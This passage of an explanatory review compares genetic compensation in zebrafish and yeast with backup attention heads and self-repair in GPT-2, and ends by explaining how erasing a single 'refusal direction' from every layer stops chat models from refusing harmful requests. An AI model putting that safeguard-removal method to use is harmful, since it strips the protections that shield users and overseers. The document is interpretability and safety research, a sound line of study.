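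This rescue shows that Emilins can compensate for the loss of Egfl7, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in the mutants. A stronger test removes the suspected substitute from the mutant. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports this test for *bag3*, a gene whose knockdown damages heart and skeletal muscle. *bag3* mutants have healthy muscles and unusually high expression of a related gene, *bag2*. Knocking down *bag2* had no visible effect in normal embryos, but in *bag3* mutants it caused severe heart and muscle defects like those caused by knocking down *bag3*. Someone who had seen only the *bag3* mutants and the *bag2* knockdowns in normal embryos would have concluded that both genes were dispensable.

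### Degraded RNA as the trigger

Rossi and colleagues already had evidence from another gene, *vegfaa*, that compensation is not a response to a shortage of the missing protein, which would be the obvious trigger. *vegfaa* mutants expressed more of the paralog *vegfab*, but directly blocking the function of the Vegfaa protein did not increase *vegfab* expression.

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, suspected instead that the mutant gene's RNA triggers compensation. Many damaging mutations put a stop signal too early in a gene's RNA, and cells destroy such RNA through a quality-control process called nonsense-mediated decay. The researchers used several genes in zebrafish and in mouse cells to test whether this destruction raises the expression of related genes, a response they call transcriptional adaptation.

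| What the researchers changed | Did the related gene's expression rise? |
|---|---|
| Mutated a gene so that the cell destroyed its RNA | Yes |
| Used mutations with an early stop signal whose RNA mostly survived | No |
| Mutated the gene and also inactivated Upf1, a protein needed for the decay | No |
| Mutated the gene, then supplied its normal RNA | Yes |
| Injected normal embryos with RNA lacking its protective cap | Yes |
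| Injected the same uncapped RNA with a sequence that resists decay | No |
| Deleted the whole gene or its promoter (the DNA that starts copying), leaving almost no RNA | Usually no |

The response continued even when mutants were given normal RNA, from which they could make the missing protein. Uncapped RNA also triggered the response in embryos whose own gene was intact. The trigger is therefore probably decaying RNA rather than a shortage of protein.

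Sequence similarity seems to determine which genes respond. El-Brolosy and colleagues studied three types of mouse cell, each with a different gene mutated. At least 50% of the genes with sequences similar to the mutated one became more active, compared with at most 21% of the others. When they injected zebrafish with only the parts of *hif1ab* RNA that resemble a related gene, *epas1a*, expression of *epas1a* rose, but it did not rise when they injected the dissimilar parts. RNA decay does not explain every increase, because 5 of the 12 similar genes that became more active in cells with a mutated *Actg1* gene were also more active in cells that made no *Actg1* RNA.

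If decaying RNA protects a mutant, deleting the whole gene should do more harm than damaging it, even though both eliminate the protein. Zebrafish with no *egfl7* gene had pronounced vessel defects, and their *emilin* genes responded less strongly. Fish with the promoter of another gene, *alcama*, deleted had an elongated heart chamber, but mutants with decaying *alcama* RNA did not. The result of a knockout can depend on how the experimenter disabled the gene, much as the result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value.

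### Disputes over the mechanism and its reach

Ma and colleagues studied the same response in 2019 and concluded that an early stop signal in the RNA is enough to start it, whether or not the cell then destroys the RNA. They found no role for the protein Upf1, but found that the response requires Upf3a, which promotes decay weakly or even represses it. They also injected uncapped RNA into embryos and saw no response. Sztal and Stainier, in *Transcriptional adaptation* (2020), suggest that Ma and colleagues measured expression too late, a day and a half after fertilisation. El-Brolosy and colleagues measured it after six hours, when more of the unstable RNA should have remained. Stainier supervised the El-Brolosy study, so this explanation comes from one side of the disagreement.

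The disagreement has continued. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Upf3a but not Upf1 mediates the genetic compensation response*, again found that compensation needed Upf3a and not Upf1, this time in mutants of the gene *leg1*. Both groups may be right about the genes they studied. Sztal and Stainier report that in nematode worms, blocking the worm version of Upf1 stopped the response to mutations in one gene but not in another. Blocking a different decay protein stopped the response for the second gene but not the first.

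A related gene may become more active after a mutation without compensating for it. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* lists several examples. Zebrafish *vegfaa* mutants increase *vegfab* expression but still have underdeveloped blood vessels. Mutations in two worm genes increase expression of a related gene without restoring the worms' normal reaction to a touch on the nose. These failures make sense if the response depends on the RNA's sequence, because a gene with a similar sequence may do a different job.

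The response can also depend on the stage of development. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* describes transcriptional adaptation in human cells that were starting to become neurons, but the researchers could not detect it in more mature neurons or in the adult zebrafish brain.

The broadest negative result comes from yeast. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, examined 282 wild strains with two copies of each gene. They found 2,863 cases in which one copy had a mutation that should cut its protein short. The damaged copies contributed less RNA than expected, a sign of decay, but there was no clear sign of transcriptional adaptation. Zebrafish with only one damaged copy respond more weakly than those with two, so the yeast study could have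 missed small effects. It is still strong evidence against a general rule that decaying RNA activates a substitute.

So we cannot assume that compensation explains the 80% of morphant defects that Kok and colleagues did not find in mutants. Off-target effects of the morpholinos probably caused some of those defects, and each healthy mutant needs to be tested separately for compensation.

### *TDH3*: compensation that tracks the shortage

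A shortage can trigger compensation by a different route. In *Active compensation for changes in TDH3 expression mediated by direct regulators*, Vande Zande, Siddiq and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways for one paralog to cover for another. In passive compensation, the second gene's normal activity is enough, while active compensation requires a change in its activity, expression or location in the cell.

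The yeast genes *TDH3* and *TDH2* encode almost identical versions of an enzyme that helps break down sugar. Deleting *TDH3* lowers fitness to between 93% and 98% of normal, and deleting *TDH2* has little or no effect. Deleting both lowers it to 20%. Multiplying the fitness values of the two single deletions predicts about 95%, so the interaction is roughly 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75. The double deletion shows that *TDH2* helps a cell without *TDH3*, but not whether *TDH2* becomes more active when *TDH3* is missing.

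Vande Zande and colleagues therefore measured *TDH2* in strains that expressed *TDH3* at 0%, 20%, 50%, 85% and 135% of its normal level. The less *TDH3* a strain expressed, the more *TDH2* it expressed, and *TDH2* fell below normal in the strain with extra *TDH3*. Decay of faulty RNA is an unlikely explanation, because the lower *TDH3* levels came from deleting the gene or altering its promoter, and neither change puts an early stop signal in the RNA.

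The response depends on two proteins, Rap1p and Gcr1p, that control how actively the cell transcribes both genes. In strains where a mutation in one of these regulators had lowered *TDH3* expression, *TDH2* expression did not rise. The researchers also attached the *TDH2* promoter to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so cells glowed brighter when the promoter was more active. Deleting *TDH3* made the cells brighter, but removing or altering the promoter's binding sites for Gcr1p largely eliminated the increase.

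Genes for enzymes at neighbouring steps of sugar breakdown also became more active when *TDH3* fell. The cell seems to turn up the whole pathway, including *TDH2*, so it is hard to say whether evolution favoured *TDH2* as a backup or whether the backup is a side effect of regulators the two genes share. The experiments also don't show how much of the protection comes from the extra *TDH2* and how much from the amount a normal cell already makes.

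### Canalization and Hsp90

Compensation for *egfl7* or *TDH3* hides the loss of one particular gene. The biologist Conrad Waddington described a broader kind of stability in *Canalization of Development and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters* (1942). He argued that development tends to reach the same end result despite small differences in genes or surroundings, and called this canalization. He pointed out that wild-type animals, those with the form usual in nature, tend to vary less than mutants.

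If canalization hides genetic differences, weakening the mechanism behind it should expose them. Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist tested this in *Hsp90 as a Capacitor for Morphological Evolution* (1998). Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins take and keep their working shape. Many of the proteins that depend on it carry signals during development. Fruit flies cannot live without Hsp90, so Rutherford and Lindquist used flies with one defective copy of its gene, or gave normal flies a drug that inhibits the protein.

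A small percentage of these flies had abnormal eyes, wings, legs or other parts. The type of abnormality varied by strain, with one tending to have deformed eyes and another altered wing veins. These differences suggested that each strain already carried its own genetic variants, whose effects normal Hsp90 had hidden. If weakening Hsp90 had disrupted development at random, every strain should have shown a similar mixture of abnormalities.

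Breeding experiments supported this explanation. When Rutherford and Lindquist mated affected flies with one another for several generations, the abnormalities became much more common and eventually appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90. Selection had apparently brought together enough genetic variants to cause the abnormalities on their own.

These experiments also show that a large effect from disrupting one component does not establish that the affected function is located there. Weakening Hsp90 can change a fly's eyes, but how they change depends on other genes, and the same treatment changes the wings in a different strain. Hsp90 supports many processes but does not contain the instructions for building eyes or wings.

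### Whether selection built the buffer

Waddington thought that natural selection had favoured canalization because it kept animals close to the best form. Mark Siegal and Aviv Bergman challenged the need for this explanation in *Waddington's Canalization Revisited* (2002). They simulated populations in which each individual had a network of genes that switched one another on and off. If $s_i(t)$ is the activity of gene $i$ at step $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of gene $j$'s effect on it, then

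$$s_i(t+1)=f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t)\Big),$$

where $f$ is an S-shaped function that keeps activity between −1 (fully off) and 1 (fully on). An individual survived only if its network settled into a steady pattern, which served as its phenotype.

Such a network can absorb a change. Suppose three fully active genes contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to a fourth, for a total of 1.5. If $f$ is steep, any clearly positive total keeps the fourth gene almost fully on. Losing the largest contribution still leaves 0.9, so the fourth gene's activity barely changes.

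In the simulations, networks evolved to tolerate mutations even when no particular phenotype had an advantage, and networks with more connections became more tolerant. Individuals with unstable networks still died, but this selection favoured stability within one lifetime, not resistance to mutation. Canalization may therefore be a by-product of having a complex network that works. In a 2003 follow-up, Bergman and Siegal found that disabling almost any gene in such networks could expose hidden variation. If disabling a gene exposes hidden variation, as it did with Hsp90, that is therefore poor evidence that the gene evolved to be a buffer.

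The simulations show what can happen in a simplified network, but they don't establish what happened in flies. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (2016), a yeast study by Kerry Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues, raised a more direct doubt about Hsp90. The researchers measured the shapes of individual cells with and without a drug that inhibits Hsp90. Hsp90 tended to reduce the differences in shape among natural genetic variants, as a buffer should, but it tended to increase the effects of new mutations that had accumulated in the laboratory under little selection.

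Selection can explain the reversal. Suppose that 100 new mutations arise, and that Hsp90 hides the effects of 30, amplifies the effects of 50 and does not alter the other 20. If selection removes 90% of the mutations with visible effects and none of the hidden ones, 37 remain, and Hsp90 hides 30 of them. Someone who studied only the remaining mutations would conclude that Hsp90 hides most mutations, although it hid only 30 of the original 100.

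The fly strains did carry hidden variants, and weakening Hsp90 did expose them. But selection has already filtered the variants found in natural populations, which undermines the inference that Hsp90 makes organisms more robust to mutation in general.

### Spare copies and distributed robustness

Siegal and Bergman's networks tolerated mutations without a spare copy of each gene. In *Distributed Robustness versus Redundancy as Causes of Mutational Robustness* (2005), Andreas Wagner argued that such distributed robustness, in which parts with different functions together compensate for a loss, is at least as important as redundancy for tolerating mutations.

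Schrum and Gil (2012), in *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary networks that each have 14 proteins and 15 connections, only three of which differ. Deleting the most connected protein stops every signal from reaching its destination in one network, but leaves another route for some signals in the other. Neither network has a copy of the deleted protein, so whether any signals still get through depends on how the connections are arranged.

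Evidence from yeast supports a large role for unrelated genes in compensation. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast*, collected 9,237 pairs of genes whose joint disruption harmed growth more than either disruption alone. In 6,186 of them, the two proteins shared less than 30% of their sequence. Not all these pairs are backups, because losing two different processes can also overwhelm a cell. When the researchers kept only pairs with the same broad function and many shared partners in two kinds of gene network, 171 remained. They concluded that changes in gene expression play only a limited part in compensation between unrelated genes. Looking only for genes that become more active after a deletion would therefore miss much of this compensation.

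Whether one gene backs up another can also depend on the cell line. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, deleted both members of 678 paralog pairs in two human cell lines. Negative interactions appeared in 42 pairs, but only 12 of those pairs showed them in both lines. Across five datasets covering 19 cell lines, the median share of paralog pairs with a negative interaction in any one line was 3.6%. Between 10% and 14% of pairs had one in at least one of ten lines.

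## The GPT-2 name circuit: backup heads found by joint removal

Yeast geneticists can identify paralogs from DNA sequences before deleting any genes, but language model researchers have to find backups by removing components and measuring what changes. The best-known case involves a task much simpler than refusal in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads across 12 layers.

The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. It measured the margin between the logits of the correct name and the repeated name, where logits are the raw scores a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At a margin of 0 the two names are equally likely,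 and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

### How the model picks the name

Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads. Some early heads detect that a name has appeared twice. Heads in later layers use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name. Three heads near the end, the name movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two other late heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

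The researchers removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This average preserves grammatical information but removes the information that a name is repeated. An average over the original sentences would have kept both.

Removing all three name movers at once lowered the margin by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then searched again for heads that directly affect the output, with the name movers removed. They selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the name movers, two copy both names, and two mainly attend to the repeated name.

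The circuit remained incomplete even with the backup heads. If a circuit is complete, removing the same set of its heads from both the circuit and the whole model should leave the two with similar margins. The circuit passed this test for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found some for which the two margins differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the normal margin.

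### Removing eleven heads together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared removing the heads in groups with removing them one at a time. It used zero ablation and its own test sentences, on which the intact model's margin was 2.57. The table shows how far the margin fell.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
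| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Heads add their contributions to the residual stream, so the expected effect of removing several heads is the sum of their separate effects, rather than the product used for yeast. Removing all eleven heads did almost twice the expected damage, while removing random sets of the same size had roughly additive effects. Much of the excess comes from the two groups interacting. Their separate effects of 0.28 and 0.30 add up to an expected fall of 0.58, which leaves 0.72 unexplained.

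Someone who removed only one group at a time would conclude that the backups matter slightly more than the primary heads. Gong and colleagues also measured how strongly each group's output directly favours "Mary" over "John", and got a very different ranking.

| Group | Direct contribution in the intact model | After removing the primary heads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
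| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The eight documented backups already contributed 0.57, so they were not strictly dormant. They also provided only about half of the compensation, since their contribution rose by about 1.1 and that of the other 133 heads by about 1.2. The paper's introduction overstates the backups' role by attributing the small loss to them.

The backups could help by doing more than usual or by continuing as usual. To separate these effects, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by 0.57 more than removing the primary heads alone. Removing the backups as well as the primary heads lowers it by 1.02 more (1.30 − 0.28). Roughly half of the backups' help therefore comes from a change in their output, and the rest comes from their normal activity. The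 experiments on the yeast gene *TDH2* could not separate these two sources of protection.

The change is gradual, as it was for *TDH2*. When the researchers scaled down the primary heads' output in four equal steps, the size of the backup heads' output rose in nearly equal steps, to 15% above normal.

With all eleven heads removed, the margin is still 1.27, or odds of about 3.6 to 1 in favour of "Mary". Removing both groups together shows a large overlap in what they do, but other parts of the model still support the right answer.

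### Why measurements on the intact model can miss a backup

A truly dormant backup would be harder to find. Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup and a component that plays no part in the task can have identical results on all three common measurements of a component in the intact model: its activity, the effect of changing it very slightly (its gradient) and the effect of removing it.

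The proof consists of an example, which in simplified form is a model with the margin

$$m = q + (1-q)\,b .$$

Here $q$ is 1 while the primary component works and 0 once it is removed, and $b$ is the backup's activity. Another component, $n$, has no effect on the margin, so it does not appear in the formula. Both $b$ and $n$ are normally 1.

While the primary component works, $q$ = 1 and the formula gives $m$ = 1 whatever the value of $b$. Removing the backup or changing it slightly therefore has no effect. The same is true of $n$, so $b$ and $n$ give identical results on all three measurements.

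Removing the primary component sets $q = 0$, so the formula becomes $m = b$. The backup keeps the margin at 1, and removing the backup as well lowers it to 0. Removing $n$ still doesn't change the margin.

Any importance score calculated from those three measurements therefore gives $b$ and $n$ the same value. Testing more components one at a time would not help, and these tests would miss a dormant refusal feature in the same way. But the proof doesn't show that perfectly dormant components are common, and it doesn't rule out finding backups from other evidence, such as which heads tend to be active together.

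### Searching after the primary heads are gone

The example suggests a way to search. Gong and colleagues remove each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that already lacks the primary heads, and score the candidate by how much its effect grows. If $z$ stands for the logits of the intact model and $z_S$ for the logits after removing the primary set $S$, the score of head $u$ is

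$$\mathrm{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}})-\mathcal{E}(z-z_{\{u\}}).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. For a change $v$, it is the average over the test sentences of

$$\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_i$ weighted by those probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero, as it should, because this leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score covers all possible next tokens, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer.

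The change in a head's effect combines all its interactions with the removed heads. With three primary heads removed, there are three pairwise interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. The method measures only their total, so it doesn't show which of them matters. It takes 283 passes through the test sentences, whereas testing every pair of the 144 heads would take 10,296.

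On the name task, this score ranked the documented backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the standard importance scores that the researchers calculated from the intact model uses gradients and reached 0.665. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one reached 0.603. Measuring effects only after the primary heads were removed reached 0.758, which is lower than 0.941 because this method also ranks highly the heads that were already important before the removal.

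The backups' effects grow because of which heads are missing, not just because the model is damaged. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the primary heads in depth and in how much removing them lowered the margin and changed the output. Removing these sets first, instead of the primary heads, gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

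The method had an AUC of 0.941, but its top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and its top 20 included six. The researchers could also find backups fairly well without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the primary heads gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the correct name gave 0.96. These results don't contradict the proof, because the first ranking compares heads with each other and the second relies on knowing what a name mover does.

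The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In twelve tests on four groups of heads, the score correlated only slightly with how much each head repaired (average rank correlation 0.12). In eight other models, the researchers removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by the score. This did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models. But it did more damage than removing ten heads chosen by single-head removal in only five, and in one of those the difference was negligible.

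### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

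The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In the examples examined closely, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the removal. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less.

The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They admit in a footnote that the name isn't quite accurate, because the repair is only partial and removing a layer still lowered the logit on average.

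Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it, though dropout may have encouraged the backups in GPT-2 small.

Some of the repair comes from normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the final residual-stream vector to a standard size. Suppose one component adds 3 along one axis and another adds 4 along a perpendicular axis, so the total has length 5. After rescaling to length 1, the second component contributes 4/5 = 0.8. If the first component is removed, the total has length 4, and the second component contributes 1 after rescaling. Its contribution rises by a quarter, although its own output hasn't changed.

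Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They attributed part of it to normalization and part to a few neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), they concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

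Normalization seems to account for only a small share of the repair in the cases measured since. When Gong and colleagues fixed the rescaling at its normal value, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, so normalization accounted for roughly a fifth. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at 4.5% or less in four larger models that judged whether statements were true. The two studies used different tasks and measures of repair, so neither figure applies to models in general.

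### Backups and brakes

A later component can compensate for a removed head by contributing more, as a backup does, or by opposing the answer less. Suppose a primary head adds 2 to the margin and a later component subtracts half of whatever the primary head adds. The intact margin is 2 − 1 = 1. Removing the primary head lowers the margin to 0, a loss of 1 rather than 2, because the later component no longer subtracts anything. This looks like self-repair even though the model has no substitute for the primary head.

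Joint removal can also make a brake look like a backup. Removing only the brake raises the margin from 1 to 2, a loss of −1, and removing only the other component lowers it to 0, a loss of 1. These losses add up to 0, but removing both components also lowers the margin from 1 to 0, a loss of 1. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses, as it would with a backup. Removing the suspected backup alone distinguishes the two cases, because performance improves if it is a brake and stays the same or gets worse if it is a backup.

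In the name circuit, negative heads seem to matter at least as much as backup heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, removed heads by replacing their outputs with those from sentences containing other names. Removing one of the negative name movers from the intact model raised the margin by 1.25. After the three name movers were removed, removing the same negative head lowered the margin by 0.27. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) compares whole groups of heads and finds that the primary heads interact more strongly with the negative heads than with the backups, by 0.75 under mean ablation and 0.41 under zero ablation.

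*ObserverBench* (2026) reproduces the backup heads' known behaviour when whole groups are removed, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large differences between individual backups. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, and one that normally hurt performance began to help. Wang and colleagues chose their cutoff for the group arbitrarily, so it isn't surprising that its members differ.

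Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair in general is a weakening of existing opposition. They reduced the signal from two of the name movers in steps and measured how ten later heads responded. Seven of them contributed more to the right answer, roughly in proportion to the signal removed. The strongest response, seven times the next largest, came from a negative name mover.

These results are good evidence that backups don't suddenly switch on, but weaker evidence that all compensation comes from brakes. A contribution that rises steadily as the primary signal falls could come from a brake easing off or a backup contributing more, and the eight backups together already pushed the output toward the right name in the intact model. The researchers also note that their tests cannot distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves.

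### Repair within a single run

Backup heads resemble *TDH2* but compensate differently. A yeast cell that lacks *TDH3* makes more *TDH2* RNA, which takes time and depends on regulatory proteins. In an ablated model, the weights stay fixed, and the later layers apply their usual calculations to a different residual stream.

A head in an earlier layer, or in the same layer, receives unchanged inputs, so it can compensate for the missing head only through what it normally contributes. The repair doesn't change the model, so if the experimenter restores the missing head, the next run is normal.

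Fixed weights also make the experiments easier to interpret, because researchers can replay a run exactly and hold a suspected backup at its normal output. Geneticists can rarely block a gene's response to another gene's loss without also disturbing its normal activity.

### Partial overlap in the Greater-Than circuit

Components can also overlap when neither is dormant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending is a number greater than 32. They measured the average logit of the endings above the starting year minus the average logit of the others. To remove an MLP layer, they replaced its output with its average over prompts in which the starting year ended in 01, so that almost any ending would be valid.

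Removing the second MLP layer lowered this measure by 0.374, and removing the third lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891. Geneticists would call this interaction negative because they record the effect on fitness, not the amount of damage. Each layer partly compensated for the loss of the other, so the single removals understated their combined importance by about a fifth.

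Other pairs of layers showed the opposite pattern. Removing the first MLP layer together with the second, third or fourth did less damage than the sum of the single removals. This makes sense if the later layers depend on the first one's output, because removing the first layer already partly disrupts them. So within the same few layers, some functions overlap and some layers depend on earlier ones.

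### Two meanings of "redundancy"

Some interpretability papers use "redundancy" to describe cases where removing components together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects, a pattern that Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute to a chain. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed sparse autoencoder features from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data from single cells. The effect of removing two related features together was about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was about 59%. Kendiukhov concluded that the features carry much of the same information, because removing the third made little further difference.

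A geneticist would suspect that the two components share a pathway, as with positive genetic interactions in yeast. In a shared pathway, the output needs both components, and neither can replace the other.

Some of the confusion may arise because experimenters can also start with a broken model and restore its components. This reverses the pattern, as the following table shows for an output that is 1 when the circuit works and 0 when it fails.

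| Circuit | Loss from removing A, B, both | Gain from restoring A, B, both |
|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both components are needed | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

Less-than-additive effects therefore indicate backup when the experimenter restores components. When the experimenter removes components, as Kendiukhov did, these effects suggest that some components depend on others, or that the measure can't register more damage.

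Joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate effects can also arise between components that neither depend on each other in a chain nor share a job. In the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the margin by 4.75 and removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, far less than the sum of 6.19. Under Kendiukhov's usage, the two groups would be highly redundant. But once the circuit was gone, the other heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so removing them too repaired some of the damage.

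## Erasing the refusal direction across a whole model

Andy Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal circuit, as other researchers had done for the name task. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 post that previewed their paper, describes a search for individual heads and neurons that contribute to refusal. The search gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight into how it worked, so they looked for a direction in the residual stream instead. Their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that erasing one direction largely stopped 13 chat models from refusing harmful requests, which is the basis for the claim that refusal depends on a single direction.

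### Finding the direction and erasing it

The researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream near the end of each request. The direction is the difference between the two average vectors, scaled to length 1:

$$r=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}.$$

Each layer gives its own difference, so they tested the candidates on further harmful requests and kept the one that worked best.

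They erased the refusal direction $r$ with the projection given earlier, $x' = x - r\,(r\cdot x)$, where $r\cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $r$. In two dimensions, suppose $r=(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x=(5,\ 10)$. Then $r\cdot x = 3 + 8 = 11$, and subtracting $11r=(6.6,\ 8.8)$ from $x$ leaves $(-1.6,\ 1.2)$, which has no component along $r$. The part of $x$ at right angles to $r$ is unchanged.

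They erased the refusal direction at every layer and every token, including the tokens the model generated in its reply. No component could then use that direction to pass information to a later one.

They also ran the opposite experiment. On harmless requests, they raised the signal along $r$ at a single layer to its average level on harmful requests. This tests whether a signal along $r$ is enough to make the later layers produce a refusal.

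### Results in thirteen models and a replication

The researchers tested the 13 models, which had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. Erasing the direction made stock refusal phrases much rarer, and Llama Guard 2 classified many more of the replies as harmful. The increase in harmful replies helps rule out the possibility that the erasure just broke the models, because Llama Guard 2 would have classified gibberish as safe.

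Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful". This was less surprising, since other researchers had already induced refusal in similar ways. The new result was an intervention that reliably removed refusal and left the model coherent.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the erasure in seven models, most of them newer. A judge model scored the replies to harmful requests, giving higher scores to more harmful help. The table also gives results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

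| Model | Harmful-help score, intact | Harmful-help score, direction erased | TruthfulQA, intact | TruthfulQA, direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 | 78.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 79.1 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 79.7 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 46.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4 | 68.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 58.7 |
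| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 63.4 |

Scores on three other benchmarks, covering science questions, arithmetic problems and general knowledge, changed by at most 2.6 points. TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points in every model, an exception that Arditi and colleagues had also found. Many TruthfulQA questions concern misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which models tend to handle cautiously, so the direction probably represents something broader than refusal.

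Erasing any direction from every vector might disrupt refusal, so the experiment needs a control. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, reproduced the result in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and also erased a random direction. Erasing the refusal direction made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, but erasing the random direction did not.

The original researchers called $r$ the refusal direction for convenience, but said it might represent harm, danger or something with no simple name. Their two sets of requests can't settle this, because the harmful requests were also the ones that the models refused. The researchers did not know how the models compute the direction from a request or turn it into a refusal. They also thought that a better method might find a cleaner direction, and they were not certain that future models would behave the same way. Even in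 the researchers' own tests, the Llama-2 models still refused many harmful requests after the erasure when given their default system prompt, a standing set of instructions that comes before the user's request.

### Ten writers on one line

The erasure uses only one vector, but it is not a single-component knockout. According to the post, editing the model's weights could produce the same result, but the edit would have to change every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

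Suppose that ten components each write 1 unit along $r$ on a harmful request, and that the model refuses if the total is at least 3. Removing any one component leaves 9, so the model still refuses. An experimenter would have to remove eight components, leaving 2, to stop the refusal, but erasing the direction reduces the total to 0 in one step.

| Circuit | Intact | One writer removed | Direction $r$ erased |
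|---|---|---|---|
| Ten components write 1 unit each along $r$ | 10, refuses | 9, refuses | 0, complies |
| One component writes all 10 units along $r$ | 10, refuses | 0, complies | 0, complies |
| Five components write 1 unit each along $r$, and five write 1 unit each along a second line that later layers also use | 10, refuses | 9, refuses | 5, refuses |

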